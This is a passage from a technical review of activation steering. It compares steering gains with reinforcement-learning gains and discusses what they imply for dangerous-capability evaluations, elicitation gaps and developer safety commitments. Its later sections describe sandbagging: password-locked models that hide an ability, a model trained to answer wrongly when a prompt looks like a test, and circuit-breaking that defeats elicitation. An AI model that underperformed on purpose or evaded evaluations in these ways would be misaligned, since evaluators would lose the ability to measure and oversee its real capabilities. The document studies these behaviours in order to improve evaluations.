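where $v$ is the predicted velocity and $y$ the prompt. The reward plays no part in this fit. As a comparison, they also tried untrained vectors, made by averaging the difference between the two generators' activations. The table gives the share of the reward gain from reinforcement learning that each kind of vector recovered:

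| Generator | What the reward measures | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, no KL penalty | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the image | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
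| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Visual puzzles checked by rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The rows on text and composition matter most here, because a preference score can rise through a change of style. The original SD3.5-M wrote the requested text exactly in 21.4% of attempts, the RL-tuned version in 62.9% and the steered one in 60.2%. Fitting the text vectors on 64 prompts worked as well as fitting them on 10,000, so the vectors are unlikely to have memorised particular words. There is less evidence from video, because only two of the six tuned models had improved clearly enough to leave a gain worth recovering.

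Meral and colleagues tested whether the vectors help only with prompts that the generator nearly gets right anyway. They picked 146 composition prompts on which the original generator had failed from three different random starts. From a fourth start, it succeeded on 14.9% of them. Reinforcement learning raised the score on these prompts by 64 points, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain. So a constant vector can make a rare success common. But because the generator sometimes succeeded on these prompts without the vectors, the experiment is only weak evidence about prompts that it never gets right.

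Vectors trained directly on the reward reached 104.6% of the RL-tuned model's gain on text and 103.6% on PickScore. However, the PickScore model in this comparison had trained with a KL penalty, so the result does not show that vectors are better than weights in general. Without the penalty, ordinary training gained 1.69 points, compared with about 1.6 for the vectors.

### How a constant becomes specific to the prompt

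The network's attention layers explain how one shift can have a different effect on each image. In SD3.5-M, each patch of the image takes a weighted average of information from the prompt's tokens and from other patches. Let $m$ be the share of a patch's attention that goes to the prompt. Attention compares the patch's query $q$ with a key for each token. If steering moves all the prompt's keys by the same vector $\delta$, the share changes to $m'$, where

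$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q^\top \delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

and $d$ is the length of the query. The shift $\delta$ is constant, but $q$ depends on the patch and the prompt. If the exponent is 1 for one patch and −1 for another, an attention share of 30% rises to 54% in the first and falls to 14% in the second.

Experiments on the network support this account. When Meral and colleagues gave the image patches the unsteered network's representation of the prompt, while leaving everything else steered, only 20.5% of the gain on text remained. The RL-tuned model kept 26.4% of its gain after the same change, so steering and reinforcement learning seem to work largely through the same route.

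### Language models and the format of answers

For language models, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and compared the result with training all the weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, was:

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
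| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

Much of the apparent jump in ability in the first row, from almost none to a good deal, comes from formatting. The score counts only answers inside a box, which a base model seldom produces. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a different prompt and had a language model judge the answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B then solved 51.9% of GSM8K without further training.

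*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* concludes that the reasoning skills were already in the pretrained network, but its working assumption is that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. Any success with a vector would then count as evidence of an existing skill, so the experiment cannot test the assumption.

In later work by the same group, Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed more than half of the gap to full training. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The ability was certainly in the weights in this case, but the researchers could have found it by changing only the prompt.

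Du and colleagues measured format and correctness separately. They steered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct along the internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened most. A strict score required a correct answer in the trained format, and a lenient score ignored the format:

| | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
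| With steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The strict score is roughly the lenient score times the share of answers in the right format. If steering had only improved the format, the strict score would have been about 0.275 × 0.60, or 16.5%, which accounts for most of the gain. The rise in the lenient score is well within the uncertainty of the test.

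Du and colleagues also found features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the untrained model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept these features active throughout an answer, whereas in the untrained model they faded. Steering at a constant strength did not reproduce this pattern, so a fixed vector may not be able to supply some of what reinforcement learning adds in language models.

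### Knowing when to use a skill

Venhoff and colleagues separated the steps of reasoning from the timing of those steps. They compared base models with "thinking" models, which further training had taught to reason at length. Their method has four parts:

1. Sort the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. Train one steering vector per category that makes the frozen base model produce that kind of step.
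3. Run both models side by side while the base model writes the answer.
4. Where the two would choose different next tokens, use the thinking model's activations to pick a category, and steer the base model with that vector.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results for some of the pairs were:

| Training of the thinking model | Size | Base model | Base model with steering | Thinking model | Share of gap closed |
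|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed 76% of the gap for four models trained only with reinforcement learning. It closed only 11% for five models that had learned by imitating worked solutions, including one that was later trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the lower figure could also be due to poor steering vectors.

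The steered model also gets a lot of help from the thinking model, which runs alongside it and marks the places where the base model is about to do something different. When Venhoff and colleagues steered at random positions instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with no steering. The 32-billion-parameter model closed 28% of the gap on average over GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with about 77% at the usual positions. Much of the gain therefore depends on the timing, which comes from the trained model. A gain from a vector that never switches off is better evidence that the steered network had the whole ability, because the network has to supply the timing as well.

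A direction can exist in the base model without having any effect there. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on text written by a reasoning model derived from it. They averaged the base model's activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average.

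Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. A vector from the reasoning model's own activations pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither vector caused any backtracking in the base model. The base model already represented something related to backtracking, and only later training connected it to the behaviour. Finding a related direction in a model is therefore weaker evidence that the model already has an ability than producing the behaviour by steering.

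### What the unsteered model can do in many attempts

Sampling from the unsteered model can test for an ability without a steering vector. If the model solves a problem in some of its attempts, it already has the ability to solve it, though perhaps not reliably.

Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. In each case they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

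| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model could solve all 29 problems. But these are easy problems that it already solved nearly a quarter of the time, and the sample is small. Even if one in ten problems of this kind were beyond the model, a sample of 29 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

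*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider claim that RLVR makes a model find its correct solutions more often but gives it no new ones. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems, with the same prompts and a limit of 16,384 tokens for both. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before RLVR than after it when each version had 128 attempts.

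A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the competition set, the original model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Bad reasoning is less of a concern with code, because an answer has to pass every unit test.

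Yuan and colleagues dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the benefit of raising $p$ slightly is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ per unit. For a problem solved one time in eight, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so improving on it adds nothing to the score. Training spends most of its updates on problems like that, and those updates can push rarer solutions to other problems out of reach. Pass@256 can therefore fall overall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

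In their own run, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, though later in training it failed a larger number that the original had solved. Some of these changes could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second set of samples from the original model would also have included solutions to some problems that the first set missed.

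Another of their experiments, in which they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, is harder to explain by luck. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests, although those updates could only make wrong answers less likely. The correct solutions may already have been present at very low probability, so the result fits latent capability as well as new skill.

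Tool use may differ from mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in one category of tasks for agents that use tools. The original model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the RL-trained model led by 4 points with 64 attempts. On mathematics problems, where the tools did not help, neither model had a consistent lead.

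*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that without outside help RLVR mainly reweights answers the model already samples. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests the outcome depends on how close the original model is to the task. Reinforcement learning makes success more frequent if the model already succeeds sometimes, and it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of the model's ability.

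Longer training matters too. When Du and colleagues restarted a run from a plateau, it improved even on the lenient score. They attribute the plateau to a falling learning rate, which makes it a case of undertraining.

Part of the dispute is about what it means for an ability to be already present. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so no number of attempts marks the limit of its ability. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. A claim that an ability was already present should therefore include a number of attempts, as in "solved within 64 samples," because "inside the model's capability boundary" is not definite without one.

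### What a constant vector can add

The argument from constancy proves less than it seems to. Take a single unit in a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + b).$$

With $b = -0.5$, the output is positive if either input is 1, so the unit computes "or". Changing $b$ to $-1.5$ makes the output positive only if both inputs are 1, so the unit now computes "and". The change in $b$ is constant and contains no information about the inputs, and the unit still responds to them only through its frozen weights. One can say that the weights supported "and" all along, but the unit never computed it until someone chose the new constant.

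How someone found the constant therefore matters. In Meral and colleagues' direct training, each update used 576 scored images, for a total of about 750,000 rewards for the PickScore vectors and about 860,000 for the text vectors. This is reinforcement learning on a small set of parameters. It shows that the frozen network can support the better behaviour, but finding that behaviour may still have depended heavily on the training. The vectors trained to copy an RL-tuned model also depend on that model's earlier training.

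Meral and colleagues' experiments with supervised learning show that constant vectors can also carry new content. They invented six people, made ten pictures of each, and fine-tuned an image generator to draw them. Constant vectors fitted to the fine-tuned models recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, although the original generator could not have known these faces. A LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. They stress that constant vectors fell short here but not after reinforcement learning. Still, the vectors can recover three quarters of a gain even when part of what the model learned was new.

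A constant can store a face because the face is the same in every picture. The words on a sign change with each prompt, so the argument for latent capability remains strong for spelling. The argument is weaker for a preference score, which may reward one style on every prompt, because a constant could store that style too.

Meral and colleagues also fitted constant vectors to random weight changes whose effect was about as large as that of reinforcement learning. The vectors removed 44.0% and 32.6% of the fitting error for two random changes, compared with 86.5% and 68.8% for the changes from reinforcement learning, so they reproduced the latter about twice as well. The comparison also shows that a constant vector can reproduce a good part of almost any small weight change, so a recovery of 30% or 40% would mean little.

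A vector with few parameters can store little information, but it can still trigger complex behaviour, just as a short password can unlock a large capability that researchers have hidden in a model for testing. A large effect from a tiny vector therefore suggests that the ability was already in the network, but a small effect doesn't show that the network has little ability. Different vectors can also work about equally well. Two sets with nearly equal gains on text had a cosine similarity of only 0.33, so failure along one direction is weak evidence that others would fail.

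A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts is also far from reliable. If a task needs five steps in a row and the model gets each right once in 64 tries, it completes the task about once in a billion attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. Someone also has to recognise the one correct attempt, which is easy with unit tests and hard for an essay or a medical diagnosis. Some failures can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a glass. For many purposes, reliability is the ability that matters, so training or steering that provides it adds a real ability, even if the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

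### How to test a particular gain

These checks apply to a gain that has already held up on fresh data.

1. Match the conditions. Give the steered and unsteered policy the same prompt template, sampling temperature, token limit and rule for reading answers, and score correctness separately from format. A template can hold a model back, as the empty thinking block did in Lin and colleagues' runs, and a vector that undoes it will look like new skill. Try a better prompt as well. In one of Du and colleagues' comparisons, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500 the same change closed only about a third of the gap.

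2. Sample the unsteered policy many times on the problems that steering fixes. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the standard estimate from $n$ attempts of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. For a problem with 2 correct answers in 256 attempts, pass@64 is 44%. Draw a second set of samples from the unsteered policy to see how many problems become "solvable" by luck, and read the reasoning behind the rare successes.

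3. Compare an untrained vector with a trained one. A difference of averages that gives the gain is the better evidence of latent capability, because nobody optimised it for the score. If only a trained vector works, report how many rewards or examples went into it. The failure of an untrained vector proves little, since averaging recovered only 12% of the gain on image composition and fitting recovered 96%.

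4. Test on tasks outside the set used to fit the vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, vectors trained on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the harder MATH problems to 48.7%, compared with 40.8% for full training on the same data. Such a vector can't be storing GSM8K answers, though it may be carrying over the answer format. Meral and colleagues' vectors for video puzzles recovered 84% of the gain on new kinds of puzzle, but with an interval from 53% to 124%.

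The second check also helps explain why training missed the gain. Most GRPO groups of eight contain a correct answer to learn from if the unsteered policy solves the problem one time in four, but almost none do if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

| Unsteered policy, many attempts | Vector that gives the gain | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Often solves the problems at least once | Untrained | The ability was there, and more of the same training would probably have made it reliable |
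| Often solves the problems at least once | Trained only | The ability was there but unreliable, and fitting the vector did some of the missing training |
| Almost never solves them | Untrained | The ability was there but sampling did not reach it, so training may have been on a plateau |
| Almost never solves them | Trained only | The vector may have added the ability, and the gain is weak evidence that the policy already had it |

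## What a steering gain means for dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a language model, a developer needs to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Evaluators give the model test tasks, and the score shows how well it did with a particular prompt and set of tools. That score is a lower bound on the model's ability, but to decide whether to release it, the developer needs an upper bound on what anyone could later get the model to do.

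A steering gain is direct evidence that the model's unsteered score was below its limit. Evaluators who miss such a gain in a test of dangerous capabilities underestimate a risk, which is more serious than missing one in a robot policy, where the robot drops a few more objects than it had to. It matters less here whether the ability was already in the weights. A vector trained on thousands of rewards may have added part of it, but anyone else with the weights could train a similar vector, and the result would be just as dangerous.

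### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting as much performance as possible out of a trained model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. They include better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that guide the model through a task in stages.

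The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation got out of a model and what a better method would get. If $S_0$ is the score in the evaluation and $S^*(b)$ is the best score that anyone could reach with a given level of access and effort $b$, then

$$\text{gap}(b) = S^*(b) - S_0.$$

The gap depends on $b$, so the same model can have a small gap for a user of a chat website and a large one for someone who holds the weights. Nobody can measure $S^*$ directly, because that would require trying every possible method. But if a steering gain of $g$ persists on fresh data, the gap is at least $g$ for anyone who can edit the activations.

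Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such methods add. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with the method as a model trained with compute $C'$ does without it, the gain is $C'/C$. Some of their estimates were:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
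|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues studied gained more than a factor of 5. The estimates are rough, because they come from other researchers' published results, and many of the methods help only in a narrow area. But their low cost matters for safety, because many organisations could afford to improve a frontier model, though few can afford to train one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin below the level of capability thought to be dangerous. The same argument applies to steering,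 although it was not among their five categories of method.

### Guidance for evaluators

METR (2024), a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked evaluators in its guidelines on elicitation to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. METR gave three reasons. Someone might fine-tune a stolen or openly released model. Even without fine-tuning, many users will try many prompts. A developer could also have adjusted a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the evaluation but keeps most of the ability.

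The procedure starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available tools. Evaluators then read the model's failed attempts on a development set and sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Examples are refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators fix these wherever they appear, including on the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
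- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce them on the development set but leave any that appear on the final test.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of its token budget, for example. Evaluators may either fix these on the final test or treat them as real failures once they have tried to fix them in development.

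Steering could address any of METR's three categories. A vector that stops a model from giving up early on every task fixes a spurious failure, while one that helps with chemistry but harms arithmetic is a tradeoff. Evaluators should fit the vector and choose its strength on the development set, so that selection doesn't inflate the gain. METR also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and would ideally have another team try to improve it. METR describes its categories as informed guesses it had not yet tested.

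A companion protocol from METR (2024) covers how developers turn a score into a decision. They first adjust the measured score for further elicitation and training, then compare it with a threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the planned action. For example, a developer who plans to release the weights needs to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the same concern through other evaluators' work. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research described an "evals gap", because models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. METR found that on some agent tasks the elicitation method mattered more than the model version. *Frontier Lag* also found that few academic papers report enough to estimate the gap. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

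### What developers commit to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and adds safety margins to judgments of whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

One such decision concerned Astra before its release. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI reported that early results were too strong for it to rule out this level.

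In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A lower bound on capability is enough to justify that, as is a failure to rule out High. OpenAI also concludes that none of the three reaches High in AI self-improvement. That conclusion puts an upper bound on capability, and a large elicitation gap could overturn it.

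Anthropic has moved from fixed numbers to general promises. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an earlier version specified spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date. The version in force since July 2026 mentions elicitation only in its change log. In it, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to investigate the case for risk and to publish regular risk reports, some of which must go to outside reviewers.

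In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps. In February 2026 it reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and more subjective.

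These commitments leave developers a lot of discretion. Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's chapter on risk assessment sets a minimum for fine-tuning or mentions steering. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The paper also found that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

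*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes a duty that is easier to check. Developers would publish each capability result as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions, so that others know what remains untested. They would also have to run elicitation tests before an open-weight release, because they cannot control the model afterwards. The published conditions could include whether evaluators tried steering, with which vectors, and at what strengths.

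### Testing the methods on planted abilities

To measure how often an elicitation method misses an ability, researchers need models whose true ability they already know. Password-locking is one way to make them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and a weak model's answers when it does not. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Of the training examples with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, so the model could not treat just any unusual phrase as the password.

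In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models, which look weak to an evaluator who doesn't know the password. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that steering failed in that comparison. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden ability, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

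Le and colleagues then showed that the failure depended on the form of steering. Instead of adding a vector of fixed strength, they set the activations' position along a direction to a chosen value:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

Here $v$ is the unit vector from the locked model's average activations without the password to its average activations with it. The target $t^*$ is the average position along $v$ of the activations with the password. They call this operation reference-grafting. Oh and colleagues used it on the robot policies, with successful episodes as the reference.

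Le and colleagues fitted the directions on about 40 pairs of activations and chose five layers whose edits together best reproduced the unlocked model's output probabilities. They then tested the result on new multiple-choice science questions. In these five of their eleven models, the share of the hidden ability that each method recovered was:

| Model | Accuracy hidden by the lock (points) | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the position to zero | Random noise in the weights |
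|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |

Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% across all eleven models. It recovered 99% and 94% on two locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on their Gemma-2-9B. Among locked models that write code, it recovered 92% to 105% on three specialised for coding and 39% on a general one.

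Accuracy rises in a step as the position along the direction changes, which helps explain why simpler steering fails. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state is at about −28 and the unlocked state at about +68. As Le and colleagues moved the position from one to the other, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply around 61% of the way across, and then levelled off. Setting the position to zero moves it only 29% of the way, so accuracy improves little. A vector that adds 30 also has little effect because it moves the position only to 2, while one that adds 90 moves it to 62, well past the step. An evaluator who tried only low strengths would therefore see little change in accuracy and report no gain.

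### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

Training rewards a password-locked model for giving weak answers when the password is missing. The model learns to do this, so it is not undertrained. In the 32-billion-parameter model, grafting raised accuracy by about 92 points. Because this gain comes from a difference between the training goal and the test, it can't show whether training stopped too early.

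Evaluators can also record activations from the locked model at its full performance, and grafting depends on this because it copies a value from activations in which the model is already doing well. A model that has not finished learning a skill has no such activations, or only those from its occasional successes. Some of what training adds may also be spread across too many directions for a few to capture, as in Lin and colleagues' run.

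Even for deliberate underperformance, obtaining the reference is the hard part. A few examples are enough, and they can come from a harmless subject. Directions fitted on two pairs of activations recovered 97% of the hidden accuracy in two models. Le and colleagues also fitted the direction on school science and used it to bring out hidden answers on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. But when they had to build the reference without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. Directions from models prompted to fail recovered about 0% in models locked by fine-tuning.

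Locks trained with reinforcement learning are a little closer to what might arise by accident. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% without such a cue and 4% with one, and grafting recovered 99% of the difference. But in three of the four usable runs of a version that wrote free-form answers, no graft worked while keeping the text fluent.

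Circuit-breaking, which trains a model to reroute its internal representations when the password is missing, defeated every method tested. On the circuit-broken models trained for the study, grafting recovered −11% and fine-tuning no more than 19%, although the models still had the ability when given the password. So even fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper bound on what a model can do.

Planted abilities are most useful for measuring how often a method finds an ability known to be there. If a method fails to find the planted ability in locked models, evaluators should not rely on its null results. Success on locked models is weaker evidence that the method will find natural abilities, because a natural ability may have no simple mechanism that turns it on.

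### A worked example with a threshold of 60

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 60 or higher on a test. One of its models scores 40 without steering, 46 with a steering vector, and 55 after fine-tuning.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 40, unsteered | Ability is at least 40 | Whether any other method would reach 60 |
| 46, steered | Ability is at least 46, so the first score was at least 6 points too low | How much more another vector or method would add |
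| 55, fine-tuned | Ability is at least 55, so the first score was at least 15 points too low | Whether another 5 points are within reach |

None of these results shows that the model is below the threshold. A single score of 61 by any fair method would show that the model can reach 60. To conclude that the model is safe, evaluators would also need to argue that no plausible method would add another 5 points.

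If safeguards start at 50, the same model would pass with a score of 40 or 46 but trigger the safeguards with a score of 55, so the decision depends on how hard the evaluators tried. The developer can allow for this with a margin, but a 10-point margin on the unsteered score would have been too small, because the known gap was already 15 points.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If the score is a success rate on 200 independent tasks, the 95% interval around 55 runs from about 48 to 62, which includes the threshold of 60. Under METR's protocol, a developer who needs 95% confidence would then have to collect more data or treat the model as above the threshold. About 380 tasks would bring the top of the interval down to 60. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, so adding tasks can't rule out that the model might score higher with a better method.

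The 6-point gain proves that the first score of 40 understated what the model could do, because the same weights scored higher on the same test. This holds only if the gain is larger than chance and selection would produce, the test questions were not used to fit the vector, and the scoring was the same both times.

The steering gain is a poor basis for estimating the whole gap, because the share of the training gain that steering recovers can vary widely. Here steering recovered 40% of the gain from fine-tuning. In Meral and colleagues' image and video generators, untrained vectors recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Over that range, a steering gain of 6 points could correspond to a training gain of about 8 to 50 points.

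If the vector had added nothing, the fine-tuned score would still be 55. Similarly, steering Zeng and colleagues' finished model added almost nothing, although training the same network differently added much more. A null result rules out a gain only for the vectors, layers and strengths that the evaluators tried.

How reassuring a null result is depends on how often steering finds real gaps. Suppose evaluators initially put the probability of a large gap at 50%, and steering shows a false gain in 5% of models without a large gap. If steering detects 30% of large gaps, a null result lowers the probability only to 42%. If it detects 90%, the probability falls to about 10%. Experiments on locked models can measure how often steering detects locks, but nobody has a comparable figure for natural undertraining.

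### Different causes call for different follow-ups

A 6-point steering gain looks the same whether the model is undertrained, has a latent capability, or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The next step depends on which is true.

| Case | Evidence for it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | More of the original training raises the unsteered score | Fine-tune on similar tasks before judging, and test again after each further stretch of training |
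| Latent capability | The unsteered model succeeds in some attempts, or with a better prompt | Improve prompts and tools, fine-tune on a few examples, and use the highest score |
| Sandbagging | The score drops when the prompt looks like a test | Remove signs of testing, fine-tune on correct answers, look for the cause, and recheck the model's other results |

If a model is undertrained, another month of ordinary training by its developer could take it past the threshold, even if no one tries to elicit dangerous capabilities. The safety margin therefore has to cover future training as well as better elicitation methods. The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments may help to forecast future models' abilities. A steering gain could help with such forecasts if later training moves the model in the same direction, as it did in the early steps of Lin and colleagues' run.

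Users can elicit a latent capability after release without training the model further, because together they will try far more prompts than any evaluation team. Even if the model succeeds only once in 64 attempts, that may be enough for a misuser who can easily check the answers.

Sandbagging casts doubt on every other test of the same model, including tests of its honesty, and steering alone cannot identify it. Le and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging from where a model's activations fell along their direction. This worked almost perfectly on new cases with the same cause, even on a different subject, but did no better than guessing when the cause differed.

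Fine-tuning is a sensible next step in all three cases because it can add missing skills as well as elicit hidden ones. However, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can fall short if the model explores little.

### Access, cost and side effects

One objection to counting a steering gain is that few people who misuse a model could reproduce it. Steering requires access to the activations, which people using a model through a website do not have. The AI Security Institute recommends considering the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. For a closed model with well-guarded weights, it would be reasonable to leave the 6-point gain out of an estimate of what an unskilled user could do.

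The gain still counts for a model with open weights, or one whose weights a capable group might steal. Such a group could fine-tune the model anyway, so in the example the evaluation should credit the model with at least 55. Even with a closed model, users may be able to get the same improvement without steering, just as adding one word to the prompt gave most of the gain from Sinii and colleagues' vector. If the worry is that the model itself will act harmfully, its users' skill does not limit what it can do.

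Cost is a more serious problem. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a budget of a few million dollars, and extensive fine-tuning at every checkpoint would add to that. Developers can limit the cost by matching their spending to the risk. If a model scores 10 against a threshold of 60, a 15-point gap would still leave it far below the threshold, so light elicitation is enough. If it scores 40, the same gap would bring it to 55, and skipping fine-tuning is much harder to defend.

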